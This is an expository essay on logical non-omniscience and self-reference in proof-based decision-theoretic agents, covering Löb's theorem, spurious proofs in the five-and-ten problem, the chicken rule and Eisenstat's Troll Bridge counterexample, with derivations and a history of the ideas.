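# Logical non-omniscience and self-reference in decision-theoretic agents

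## Provability, Löb's theorem and what it means to respect logic

Logical non-omniscience is the ordinary condition of not knowing everything that follows from what one knows. A chess player can know all the rules and still not know whether White has a forced win. Standard decision theory, in which an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, cannot represent this condition because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth.

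Self-reference adds a further difficulty when the agent is a program that has access to its own source code and reasons about its choices in a formal theory of arithmetic. Some of the sentences it considers are then about its own reasoning, such as "if this program finds a proof that option A is bad, it takes option B". Proving certain sentences would make them true, because the agent acts on what it proves. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if the theory proves that a sentence is true if provable, then it also proves the sentence itself. Such a proof leads a consistent agent to turn down a good option in some decision problems, and stops it from trusting an exact copy of itself in others. Perhaps the agent should sometimes disregard what it has proved, or perhaps it can obey logic fully if its designer changes something else, such as its decision rule or how it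 judges the options it will not take.

### How arithmetic describes its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and a scheme of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. In problems about self-referential agents, the agent usually uses PA as its logic, so it can prove exactly what PA proves.

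The language of PA contains only numbers and operations on them. Kurt Gödel got around this limit by giving every formula, and every finite sequence of formulas, a code number. Checking a proof is mechanical, since each line must either be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a rule, and PA can express any such check as a relation between numbers. There is therefore an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p codes a correct PA proof of the formula with code x. Putting "there is a p such that" in front of this formula and replacing x with the code of a sentence φ gives the sentence that logicians abbreviate as □φ. This sentence is about numbers, and it is true exactly when a PA proof of φ exists.

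*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, distinguishes "PA ⊢ φ" from □φ, which newcomers easily confuse. "PA ⊢ φ" is our claim, made from outside the theory, that a proof of φ exists. □φ expresses that claim as a sentence inside the theory, so PA can use it as a step in further proofs. Löb's theorem concerns the difference between the two.

Coding also makes self-reference possible. The fixed-point lemma (or diagonalisation lemma) holds that for every arithmetical formula C(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

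PA ⊢ D ↔ C(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. In other words, D is true if and only if D itself has the property C. The construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* needs nothing beyond substitution. Putting a numeral in place of a variable is mechanical, so PA can express the relation S(x, y, z): "z is the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for y into the formula with code x". Nothing prevents y from being the code of that same formula. Now let B(x) be the formula "there is a z such that S(x, x, z) and C(z)", and let k be the code of B(x). Put k into B(x) and call the resulting sentence D. By its construction, D is true exactly when the sentence that results from putting k into formula number k has the property C. But that sentence is D. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves the equivalence.

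If C is the property of having no proof in PA, the lemma yields Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it has no such proof. If PA is consistent, it does not prove this sentence, which is therefore true.

Three facts about □ carry nearly all the arguments about self-referential agents. Löb singled them out as a replacement for a more complicated set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939, and logicians now call them the derivability conditions:

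- D1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- D2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because an actual proof has a particular code number, and PA can check that number by calculation. D2 holds because a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ combine into a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 proved within PA. D1 applies only to theorems, so it does not justify the implication φ → □φ. That implication would mean that every truth has a proof, and Gödel's sentence is a counterexample.

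### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence, a sentence equivalent to its own *provability*. He wanted to know whether PA proves it or leaves it undecided. Both answers seem coherent, since the sentence would be true if it had a proof and false if it had none. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb 1955) showed that PA proves it. An earlier version of the paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the journal's referee suggested the general result now called Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

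The derivation below rests on the same conditions as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. Apply the fixed-point lemma to the property "if this has a proof, then φ", and call the resulting sentence ψ. PA then proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the fixed-point lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 2 by D2.
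4. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The assumption enters only at line 8. Everything before it holds for any φ whatever, including false ones.

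Löb added a version in ordinary language, again at the referee's suggestion. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A can be any sentence. If B is true, then A is true. That conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore so is A. By this argument every sentence is true. In arithmetic the same argument yields a theorem instead of a paradox, because it uses provability in place of truth. In ordinary language we can freely infer B from "B is true". The corresponding step from □φ to φ has to be justified, and the proof needs that step at line 8.

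For agents, the interest of the theorem lies in cases where line 8 comes from the agent's own program. MIRI's *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced an introduction to the theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, connects it with what happens "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". Levine's example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are two copies of a program called FairBot. Each can read the other's source code, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that the other cooperates with it. This looks like a standoff in which each program waits for the other. Let φ be "both copies cooperate". From the source code alone, PA can verify that if a proof of φ exists, both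 programs will find what they are looking for and cooperate. That is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem PA proves φ, and both copies do cooperate. (Real programs cannot search through proofs without limit, and Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, supplies a version of the theorem for limited proof length.)

φ is true because both programs would act on a proof of it, not because of any independent fact about them. The outcome here is good, but the derivation doesn't depend on that. Line 8 also holds for an agent that would respond to a proof of a bad outcome by bringing that outcome about, or by making the sentence about it trivially true.

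Löb also proved the theorem in a form that PA itself can derive:

PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Adding this formula to the basic rules for □ gives a modal logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL captures every principle about provability that PA proves and a propositional language can express. GL is also decidable, so a mechanical procedure can determine whether a given principle holds. When the rules of a decision problem and the agent's program can be expressed in this language, a researcher can calculate what follows from them instead of searching for a clever proof.

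### Why PA cannot vouch for itself

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ is the sentence that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ is the sentence that PA is consistent. Since ⊥ is false, □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. When φ is ⊥, Löb's theorem therefore implies that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

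If PA is consistent, it never proves of any sentence that the sentence has no proof. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ. A proof of ¬□φ would therefore yield a proof of ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that it will *not* find a proof of something, however absurd, and whenever it works out its own future behaviour it has to allow for the possibility that its logic is inconsistent.

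As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, the theorem concerns only what a system can derive within itself, and mathematicians can give good arguments for the consistency of many theories by other means. The agent, however, has to rely on its own logic.

Löb's theorem limits more than PA's ability to prove its own consistency. Every theorem of PA is true of the natural numbers, and people who use PA take this for granted. The sentences □φ → φ, taken over every φ, together express this assumption, but PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. In that case the instance is trivial, because any statement implies a theorem. If PA does not prove an unsolved conjecture, for example, it also does not prove "if PA proves this conjecture, the conjecture is true". A mathematician can add all the missing instances to PA as axioms, but Löb's theorem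 also applies to the larger theory, with □ now meaning provability in that theory.

Standard logics of knowledge, unlike provability logic, include the axiom that whatever one knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) argues that the usual axioms for knowledge and belief fail because of Löb's theorem once an agent can form self-referential sentences.

An agent can still believe φ whenever it finds a proof of φ. Löb's theorem only prevents it from proving the general claim that its proofs are reliable.

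### Omniscience and its critics

An agent's beliefs have *logical closure* if the agent believes everything that follows from what it believes. *Logical omniscience* is the idealisation that an agent is certain of every logical truth at once. Usage varies. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, defines omniscience as knowing all the implications of what one knows, and *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* uses the term for a class of closure conditions. The difference hardly matters for an agent that accepts the axioms of PA, because closure already makes it certain of every theorem of PA, including those whose shortest proofs are too long to ever be written out.

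Nobody thinks real agents are logically omniscient. Lipman, an economist, offers someone a choice between $100 and a box. The box holds nothing if the 10,000th digit of √2 is a 1, and $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not a 1. The person has all the information needed to work this out, so standard theory predicts that a rational person takes the box. Most people would have no idea what is in it. Lipman traces the problem to the "states of the world" over which decision theory spreads probability. If each state must be a consistent description, there is no state in which the box is empty, and the theory treats the box as a sure $200. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had made the general point in 1975 that anyone who models knowledge with possible worlds must either accept logical omniscience or admit logically impossible worlds. Leonard Savage, who gave subjective expected utility theory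 its classic form, wondered in 1967 whether anyone could improve the theory on this point, "or would that entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe".

Elga and Rayo (2021) make the same complaint in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, using an example in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look. Yet on the standard theory he may not, because he is already certain of the answer and would gain nothing from the tiny effort of looking.

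It is harder to say what should replace omniscience. Watson can be excused for not knowing the solution, but he should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo say that a credence function q *respects* an entailment from A to B when q(A) ≤ q(B). They show that requiring respect only for obvious entailments is still too demanding, because a long proof is a chain A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ in which each step is obvious. Respecting every step gives q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ ... ≤ q(Aₙ), so q must also respect the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, however surprising it is. They propose instead that one person can have several credence functions, each coherent and each applying under different conditions. Similarly, someone can know how to spell "dreamt" but fail to think of it when a crossword asks for a word that ends in MT.

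Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* also offers a qualified defense of omniscience, arguing that nobody can drop it without losing consistency requirements that everyone wants to keep. For example, an agent that gives only 0.9 credence to "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal" may give 0.8 to the claim that all humans are mortal and 0.7 to the claim that Socrates is. In general, if the agent's credence in the logical truth is c below 1, its credence in the general claim can exceed its credence in the instance by up to c. Titelbaum suggests answering the complaint about obscure truths by demanding certainty only in those that are sufficiently accessible to the agent, and he grants that defining "accessible" is not trivial.

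### Respecting logic, and two ways of falling short

For an agent that searches for proofs, one clear standard of accessibility is whether it has found the proof. An agent *respects logic* if it assigns probability 1 to every sentence it has proved and probability 0 to every sentence it has refuted. For an omniscient agent, this covers all theorems and all refutable sentences, while for any other agent it covers only those its search has reached so far.

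The two halves of this definition, probability 1 for theorems and probability 0 for refutable sentences, are usually equivalent. To refute φ is to prove ¬φ, and the probability axioms require P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1, so P(¬φ) = 1 exactly when P(φ) = 0. But this equivalence presupposes that the logic is consistent. In an inconsistent theory, every sentence is both a theorem and refutable, so the first half requires P(φ) = 1 for every φ and the second requires P(φ) = 0. No assignment can satisfy both. A program that followed only one of the two rules would still violate the probability axioms, because it would give φ and ¬φ the same probability, either both 1 or both 0.

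This matters because the agent cannot prove ¬□⊥ and so cannot set the inconsistent case aside. To predict itself, it has to consider what it would do if □⊥ were true, and the answer may depend on which rule its designer wrote into the program. *Troll Bridge*, an essay presenting Sam Eisenstat's results on a decision problem, introduces respect for logic as assigning probability 0 to anything refutable and later relies on assigning probability 1 to anything provable. The switch is harmless for a consistent agent, but in that problem the inconsistent case determines whether the agent gives up a good option.

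An agent can fall short of the omniscient ideal through *unfinished search*, when a proof exists but the agent has not found it. Watson is in this position, and so is the person in front of Lipman's box. No finite reasoner can escape it, since PA has infinitely many theorems. In *loosening*, the agent has found the proof but lets its beliefs or choices depart from it. For example, the person with the box might compute the digit, check the computation, find that the box must hold $200, and still treat its contents as uncertain. Limited time or memory would not justify that uncertainty.

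Dropping the assumption that agents know every theorem probably doesn't solve the problem with Löbian proofs. Most of the literature on non-omniscience is about unfinished search, but the derivation above takes only twelve routine lines, and an agent that keeps looking is likely to find an argument of that kind. *Troll Bridge* makes this point explicitly. Its argument needs only that the agent respects "proofs which it can see" and eventually sees the one in question. If that is right, an unfinished search postpones the problem, and only a change in how the agent is built, or a willingness to loosen, could remove it. Every real agent's search is unfinished, but it is much less clear whether an agent can act on every proof it has found, without loosening, and still avoid throwing away good options.

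## Self-fulfilling proofs in the five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. It knows the rules and its own source code. It should take the $10, but a simple agent that acts on what it proves can take the $5 even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

Write A for the agent's action (5 or 10) and U for the utility it receives. The universe is a short program that returns U = 5 if A = 5 and U = 10 if A = 10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, combine this universe with an agent that works as follows:

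1. Search for a PA proof, up to some large length, of a sentence of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x > y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The true payoffs are x = 5 and y = 10, so one would expect the search to find no proof with x > y and the agent to take the $10 by default.

### How the agent proves that the $10 is worthless

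Let φ be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". PA can verify each of these lines from the two programs:

1. □φ → A = 5, because a proof of φ is a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, and the agent takes the $5 when it finds one.
2. A = 5 → U = 5, by the universe's program.
3. A = 5 → A ≠ 10, because the agent takes only one bill.
4. A ≠ 10 → (A = 10 → U = 0), because a false statement implies anything.
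5. A = 5 → φ, from lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, from lines 1 and 5.
7. φ, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves φ, the agent's search succeeds, and the agent takes the $5. (Since the search has a length limit, □φ in line 1 has to mean that φ has a proof within that limit. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem covers this case if the limit is large enough.)

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring a bad result, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

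The program above is somewhat rigged, because a proof can only lead it to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs about the payoffs of both actions, shortest first, and takes the action with the higher payoff according to the first proof it finds. This agent takes the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short. But this depends on the universe being easy to predict. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, points out that if the universe runs a long computation before paying out the $10, the straightforward proof has to follow that computation while the spurious one can skip it, so the spurious proof may be shorter.

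In Slepnev's main example, a separate program searches for proofs, and the agent checks the proof it receives and takes the recommended action if the proof is valid. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program finds it and gives it to the agent, the agent takes action 1, and the proved statement is true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof does exist. Because the proof is valid, checking validity does not protect an agent from whoever chooses which proofs it sees.

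### Why the proved sentence is true

PA has not proved anything false. In logic, "if A = 10, then U = 0" is false only when A = 10 and U is not 0. The agent takes the $5, so A = 10 is false and the conditional is true. PA also proves "if A = 10, then U = 10", which is true as well. Together, the two conditionals imply the true statement A ≠ 10.

The agent goes wrong by treating this conditional as a statement of what it would get if it took the $10. If the agent does not take the $10, the conditional is true regardless of what taking it would have yielded. A comment under Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) shows that the same problem can also arise with probabilities. Suppose that action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, and that the agent relies on a procedure that assigns 99% probability to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent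 takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent takes action 2, and both conditionals turn out true. Scoring the procedure on accuracy would therefore not reveal that the agent received 995 less because it relied on the procedure.

### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

Instead of proving conditionals, an agent can use conditional probabilities. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. For the $10, this is

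E[U | A = 10] = Σ u · P(U = u and A = 10) / P(A = 10),

where the sum runs over the possible utilities u. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then P(A = 10) = 0, each term contains 0/0, and the $10 has no defined expected utility. A false antecedent makes every payoff provable in the logical version, while in the probabilistic version it leaves no payoff at all.

A logically omniscient agent that knows its own deterministic program always has this problem, because the program's output is a logical fact, which the agent is certain of before choosing. Demski and Garrabrant note that a more realistic agent can also have it, since it may work out its own action without being omniscient.

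It is tempting to reply that no real agent is ever completely certain what it will do. A cosmic ray might hit its circuits, for example. But Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that this kind of uncertainty makes the expected utility defined without making it sensible. Suppose that the agent takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, and that the damage costs $8 to repair. Conditional on taking the $10, it expects a net gain of $2, so when undamaged it takes the $5. This keeps the estimate accurate, because only damaged agents ever take the $10. The agent has correctly learned what accompanies taking the $10, but the damage is a cause of that action and not a consequence of it. (Deliberate random exploration gives the agent better evidence, though it brings difficulties of its own.)

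Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can still follow the spurious reasoning within that 95%.

### The chicken rule

The best-known repair is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent takes any action that it proves it will not take. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds it into an agent with a halting oracle, an idealised device that can tell the agent whether PA proves a given sentence. The agent works in three steps:

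1. Check each action a in a fixed order. If PA proves A ≠ a, take a immediately.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A = a → U = u. (If some action has no such u, the agent gives up.)
3. Take the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Suppose that this agent faces the five-and-ten problem and checks the $10 first. The first line of the earlier derivation, □φ → A = 5, now fails. If PA proves φ, it proves A = 10 → U = 0. It also proves A = 10 → U = 10, directly from the universe's program. It therefore proves A ≠ 10, and step 1 makes the agent take the $10. So PA now proves □φ → A = 10. Because φ is false when A = 10, this leaves no way to derive □φ → φ, the premise that Löb's theorem requires.

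If PA is consistent, the agent never has to contradict its own logic, though the rule seems to require it. Let a be the first action the agent checks, and suppose that PA proves A ≠ a. Then PA also proves that this proof exists (by D1) and that the agent's program responds to it by taking a. So PA proves A = a as well, which makes it inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it has no proof of A ≠ a.

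For an action b that comes second, guaranteeing that the rule never fires takes slightly more than consistency. The agent reaches b only if PA does not prove A ≠ a, and PA can never prove that something has no proof. If PA proved A ≠ b, it could avoid contradicting itself only by also proving that it proves A ≠ a, and it would then prove its own inconsistency. A consistent theory can prove such a falsehood about itself, but a *sound* theory, which proves only truths, cannot. Slepnev's post at first claimed that breaking the rule's assumption would make the logic inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. For PA, which mathematicians take to be sound, the rule never fires on any action.

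The second step is then safe because PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill. It proves the correct payoff, and if it also proved a different one, it would prove that the agent does not take that bill, which would trigger step 1. So the agent takes the $10. PA cannot reproduce this whole argument, because the argument assumes that PA is sound. The agent therefore makes the right choice without being able to prove in advance what it will choose.

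This agent never goes against a proof it has actually found, so in one sense it respects logic fully. But it avoids the spurious proof only because it *would* go against certain proofs if it found them. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) is uneasy about this because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also harder to state for probabilities. An agent could take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this might raise that probability only to an infinitesimal. The rule can also do harm when outcomes depend on what the agent can prove and not just on what it does.

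### Checking the best outcomes first

A proof-based agent can avoid spurious proofs without a separate chicken rule if it considers possible utilities from highest to lowest. For each utility u, it checks each action a in turn, and it takes the first a for which PA proves A = a → U = u.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent starts with U = 10 and looks for an action that PA proves yields that utility. Suppose it checks the $5 first. If PA proved A = 5 → U = 10, the agent would take the $5 and receive 5, so PA would have proved something false. There is no such proof, so the agent moves on to the $10. PA does prove A = 10 → U = 10, so the agent takes the $10 without checking whether any action pays 0.

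This procedure already contains a form of the chicken rule. If PA proved A ≠ 5, it would also prove A = 5 → U = 10, because the antecedent would be false. The agent would treat this as a proof that taking the $5 gives the best possible outcome, and would take it. So if the agent finds a proof that it does *not* take an action, it takes that action, unless it has already found another action with the same top utility.

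The order works because, if PA is sound, a spurious conditional can mislead the agent only about actions it doesn't take. When the agent acts on "A = a → U = u", it makes the antecedent true and so receives u. The original agent was vulnerable because it rejected the $10 based on a low payoff, whereas the improved agent never rejects an action for that reason.

This agent can even know its own decision without harm. Suppose it checks the $10 first. PA can verify that the first check succeeds, so PA proves A = 10. PA therefore also proves A ≠ 5 and, vacuously, that if A = 5 the payoff is 10. But by then the agent has already acted on a correct conditional about the $10, so self-knowledge alone does not explain why the first agent took the wrong bill.

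Benson-Tilsen proves that the search order matters in general. In the paper's model, the agent checks a separate list of utilities for each action, records the first one that PA proves, and takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The universe responds only to the action taken, and PA can prove the true payoff of each action. Suppose the list for the $10 begins with 0, and the list for the $5 begins with 5. If PA proves A ≠ 10, the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5. PA can verify this, which gives □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ≠ 10, and the agent takes the $5. Benson-Tilsen shows that starting every list at the highest possible utility is the only order that guarantees the best available outcome in all such universes. A later theorem extends the conclusion to a much wider class of agents that consult a provability oracle. To do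 as well as possible in every simple universe, these agents must play chicken with each of their actions, explicitly or otherwise.

### From forum posts to modal logic

Most of these ideas first appeared on the forum LessWrong, where they grew out of Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT). In UDT, an agent chooses the policy that gives the best expected result, assuming that its algorithm always follows that policy. Slepnev's 2010 post gave a version that a programmer could write down, in which the agent searches for proofs up to a fixed length and takes the action for which it has proved the largest utility. The post already contained the argument behind the implicit chicken rule. If the agent could derive a contradiction from the assumption that it takes some action, it could also derive an arbitrarily high utility for that action, and would therefore take it.

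The length limit was a problem because nothing about the universe determines what it should be, and an agent that stopped at the first proofs it found might stop at spurious ones. Vladimir Nesov had stated the explicit chicken rule by April 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In a post of December 2011, Slepnev combined this rule with the oracle, which removed the need for a limit. Nesov returned to agents without an oracle in March 2012, in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. Later that month, Slepnev posted his example of a malicious proof search and credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs were a problem for UDT. The community's page on *ambient decision theory*, another name for the proof-based approach, lists these posts together.

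By early 2015, researchers had restated the agent in the modal logic GL, which let them calculate its choices mechanically. They replaced each question to the oracle with a formula containing □ and had the agent go through the outcomes from best to worst, so it needed no separate chicken rule.

### Why an agent would reason about its own source code

A simpler method than proof search solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent ignores its own source code, treats the universe as a function of its action, and compares the results of putting in 5 and 10. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post asked what proof search added to this method, which replaces every call to the agent with a constant. For problems where those calls are easy to find, Slepnev replied, "Admittedly, not much."

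Substituting a constant for the agent's action fails when the agent's decision also appears somewhere the agent has not marked as its own. Soares and Fallenstein describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that replaces only its own action with a constant treats its copy's action as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The copy reasons in the same way, and both get 1. A proof-based agent can instead prove that the two programs always give the same output, so that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

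Replacing both outputs at once would fix the simpler method, but someone would then have to tell the agent where its copies are, including any that behave identically but have different code. Benson-Tilsen grants that evaluating policies from outside would give correct answers in the paper's simple universes, but keeps the self-referential version to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that whoever states a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and marked where the agent goes. Making that division is most of the difficulty, and an agent inside the world has to do it for itself.

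They also say that the five-and-ten problem interests them mainly because it shows how unclear the idea of an action's consequences is, even when the agent knows everything about its situation. They are less worried that future machines will get into trouble by predicting their own actions. People don't seem to have this difficulty. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might imagine taking the $5 and think "I'd have to be blind!", but this odd prediction does no damage because the $10 still looks better. The formal agent makes its odd prediction about the $10, so it takes the $5 and never finds out what the $10 would have brought.

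## Troll Bridge for an agent that acts on proofs

In the five-and-ten problem, the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, and an agent that follows the chicken rule chooses correctly. The rule no longer ensures a correct choice if the payoff also depends on whether the agent's logic is consistent. Sam Eisenstat constructed such a problem to refute a conjecture about proof length.

### The conjecture and Eisenstat's counterexample

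An agent that rejects an action needs a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if it had taken that action. The logical conditional is a poor substitute because it is trivially true for any action the agent does not take. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if PA has a short proof of φ → ψ, and either no proof of φ → ¬ψ or only a much longer one, then ψ would have been true if φ had been true. This gives the right answer in the simplest five-and-ten problem, because the straightforward proof about the $10 is shorter than the spurious one.

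Eisenstat's reply, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, needs only a very short universe and a very short agent. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. (It has no reason to search further, because action 2 clearly pays 5.)

Since PA is consistent, one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. To see why, let H be the sentence "A = 1 and U ≠ 0", and add H to PA as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory proves each of these lines:

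1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, because the agent takes action 1 only if it finds such a proof.
3. PA proves A = 1, because PA can check the proof in line 2 and work out how the agent responds to it.
4. PA proves H, from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA does not refute H, from lines 1 and 4.

Line 5 amounts to saying that PA with H added is consistent. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes H, which means it proves A = 1 → U = 0.

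PA does not prove the opposite, A = 1 → U ≠ 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA can verify this, so if PA proved that action 1 never yields 0, it would also prove its own consistency. Garrabrant's criterion therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. The agent finds no proof that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 2 and gets 5.

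Eisenstat does not insist that the right answer is 10, since the best beliefs about the untaken action might split the probability between 10 and 0. Even so, it is surprising for a theory of counterfactuals to assign all the probability to the less plausible outcome.

### The troll and the bridge

Readers found this example hard to follow in its abstract form, and Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Troll Bridge* retells it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being on the bridge when it explodes. Write C for "the agent crosses". The utilities are:

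- U = +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent.
- U = −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, that is, if □⊥ is true.
- U = 0 if the agent does not cross.

The agent is a proof-based agent that considers the best outcomes first:

- If PA proves C → U = 10, cross.
- Otherwise, if PA proves ¬C → U = 10, don't cross.
- Otherwise, if PA proves C → U = 0, cross.
- Otherwise, don't cross.

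As in the five-and-ten problem, this order contains an implicit chicken rule, so a proof of ¬C would make the agent cross at the first check.

Let X be the sentence C → U = −10, "crossing gives −10". The aim is to show that PA proves □X → X. Since X is itself a conditional, it is enough to assume both □X and C and derive U = −10. PA can carry out each step:

1. □X, by assumption.
2. C, by assumption.
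3. □(C → U = 10) or □(C → U = 0), from line 2, because the agent crosses only on one of these proofs.
4. □¬C, from lines 1 and 3, because U cannot have two different values.
5. □(C → U = 10), from line 4, because a false statement implies anything.
6. □□(C → U = 10), from line 5 by D3.
7. □(□(C → U = 10) → C), by D1, because PA proves that the agent crosses if its first check succeeds.
8. □C, from lines 6 and 7 by D2.
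9. □⊥, from lines 4 and 8.
10. U = −10, from lines 2 and 9, by the troll's rule.
11. □X → (C → U = −10), from lines 1 to 10, which no longer depends on either assumption.
12. X, from line 11 by Löb's theorem, since line 11 is □X → X.

So PA proves that crossing gives −10. If it also proved that crossing gives 10 or 0, lines 4 to 9 would describe a real contradiction in PA. If PA proved that staying off the bridge gives 10, it would also prove that the agent crosses, because it proves that staying gives 0. But the agent would then stay, making that theorem false. PA is sound, so none of the first three checks succeeds. The agent takes the stream and gets 0.

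Demski's own proof goes straight from conflicting proofs about crossing to the inconsistency of PA. Lines 4 to 9 supply the missing steps, based on what a reader worked out in the comments. They are needed because "crossing gives −10" and "crossing gives 10" do not contradict each other. Together they imply only that the agent doesn't cross. The contradiction arises because this agent crosses if it finds a proof that it won't. So the argument depends on the chicken rule, which protects the agent in the five-and-ten problem. Demski describes this as a catch-22, since an agent without the rule would again be exposed to the much more common spurious proofs.

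Demski applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Another reader pointed out that this is not valid in general, because A → (□B → B) does not guarantee A → B. For example, if A is the sentence □B → B, the premise is trivial and the conclusion would be (□B → B) → B for every B. When B is ⊥, this is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency. The derivation above avoids the problem by making crossing part of X, which leaves no open assumption at line 11.

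The same steps cannot prove an absurd claim about crossing such as "if the agent crosses, then 1 = 2". To use Löb's theorem, PA must derive the claim from the assumption that the claim is provable. Assuming a proof of the absurd claim, along with C, does lead to □⊥, but 1 = 2 does not follow from □⊥ in PA, because PA cannot prove that everything it proves is true. U = −10 does follow, because the troll blows up the bridge whenever □⊥ is true.

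### A sensible refusal and a strange belief

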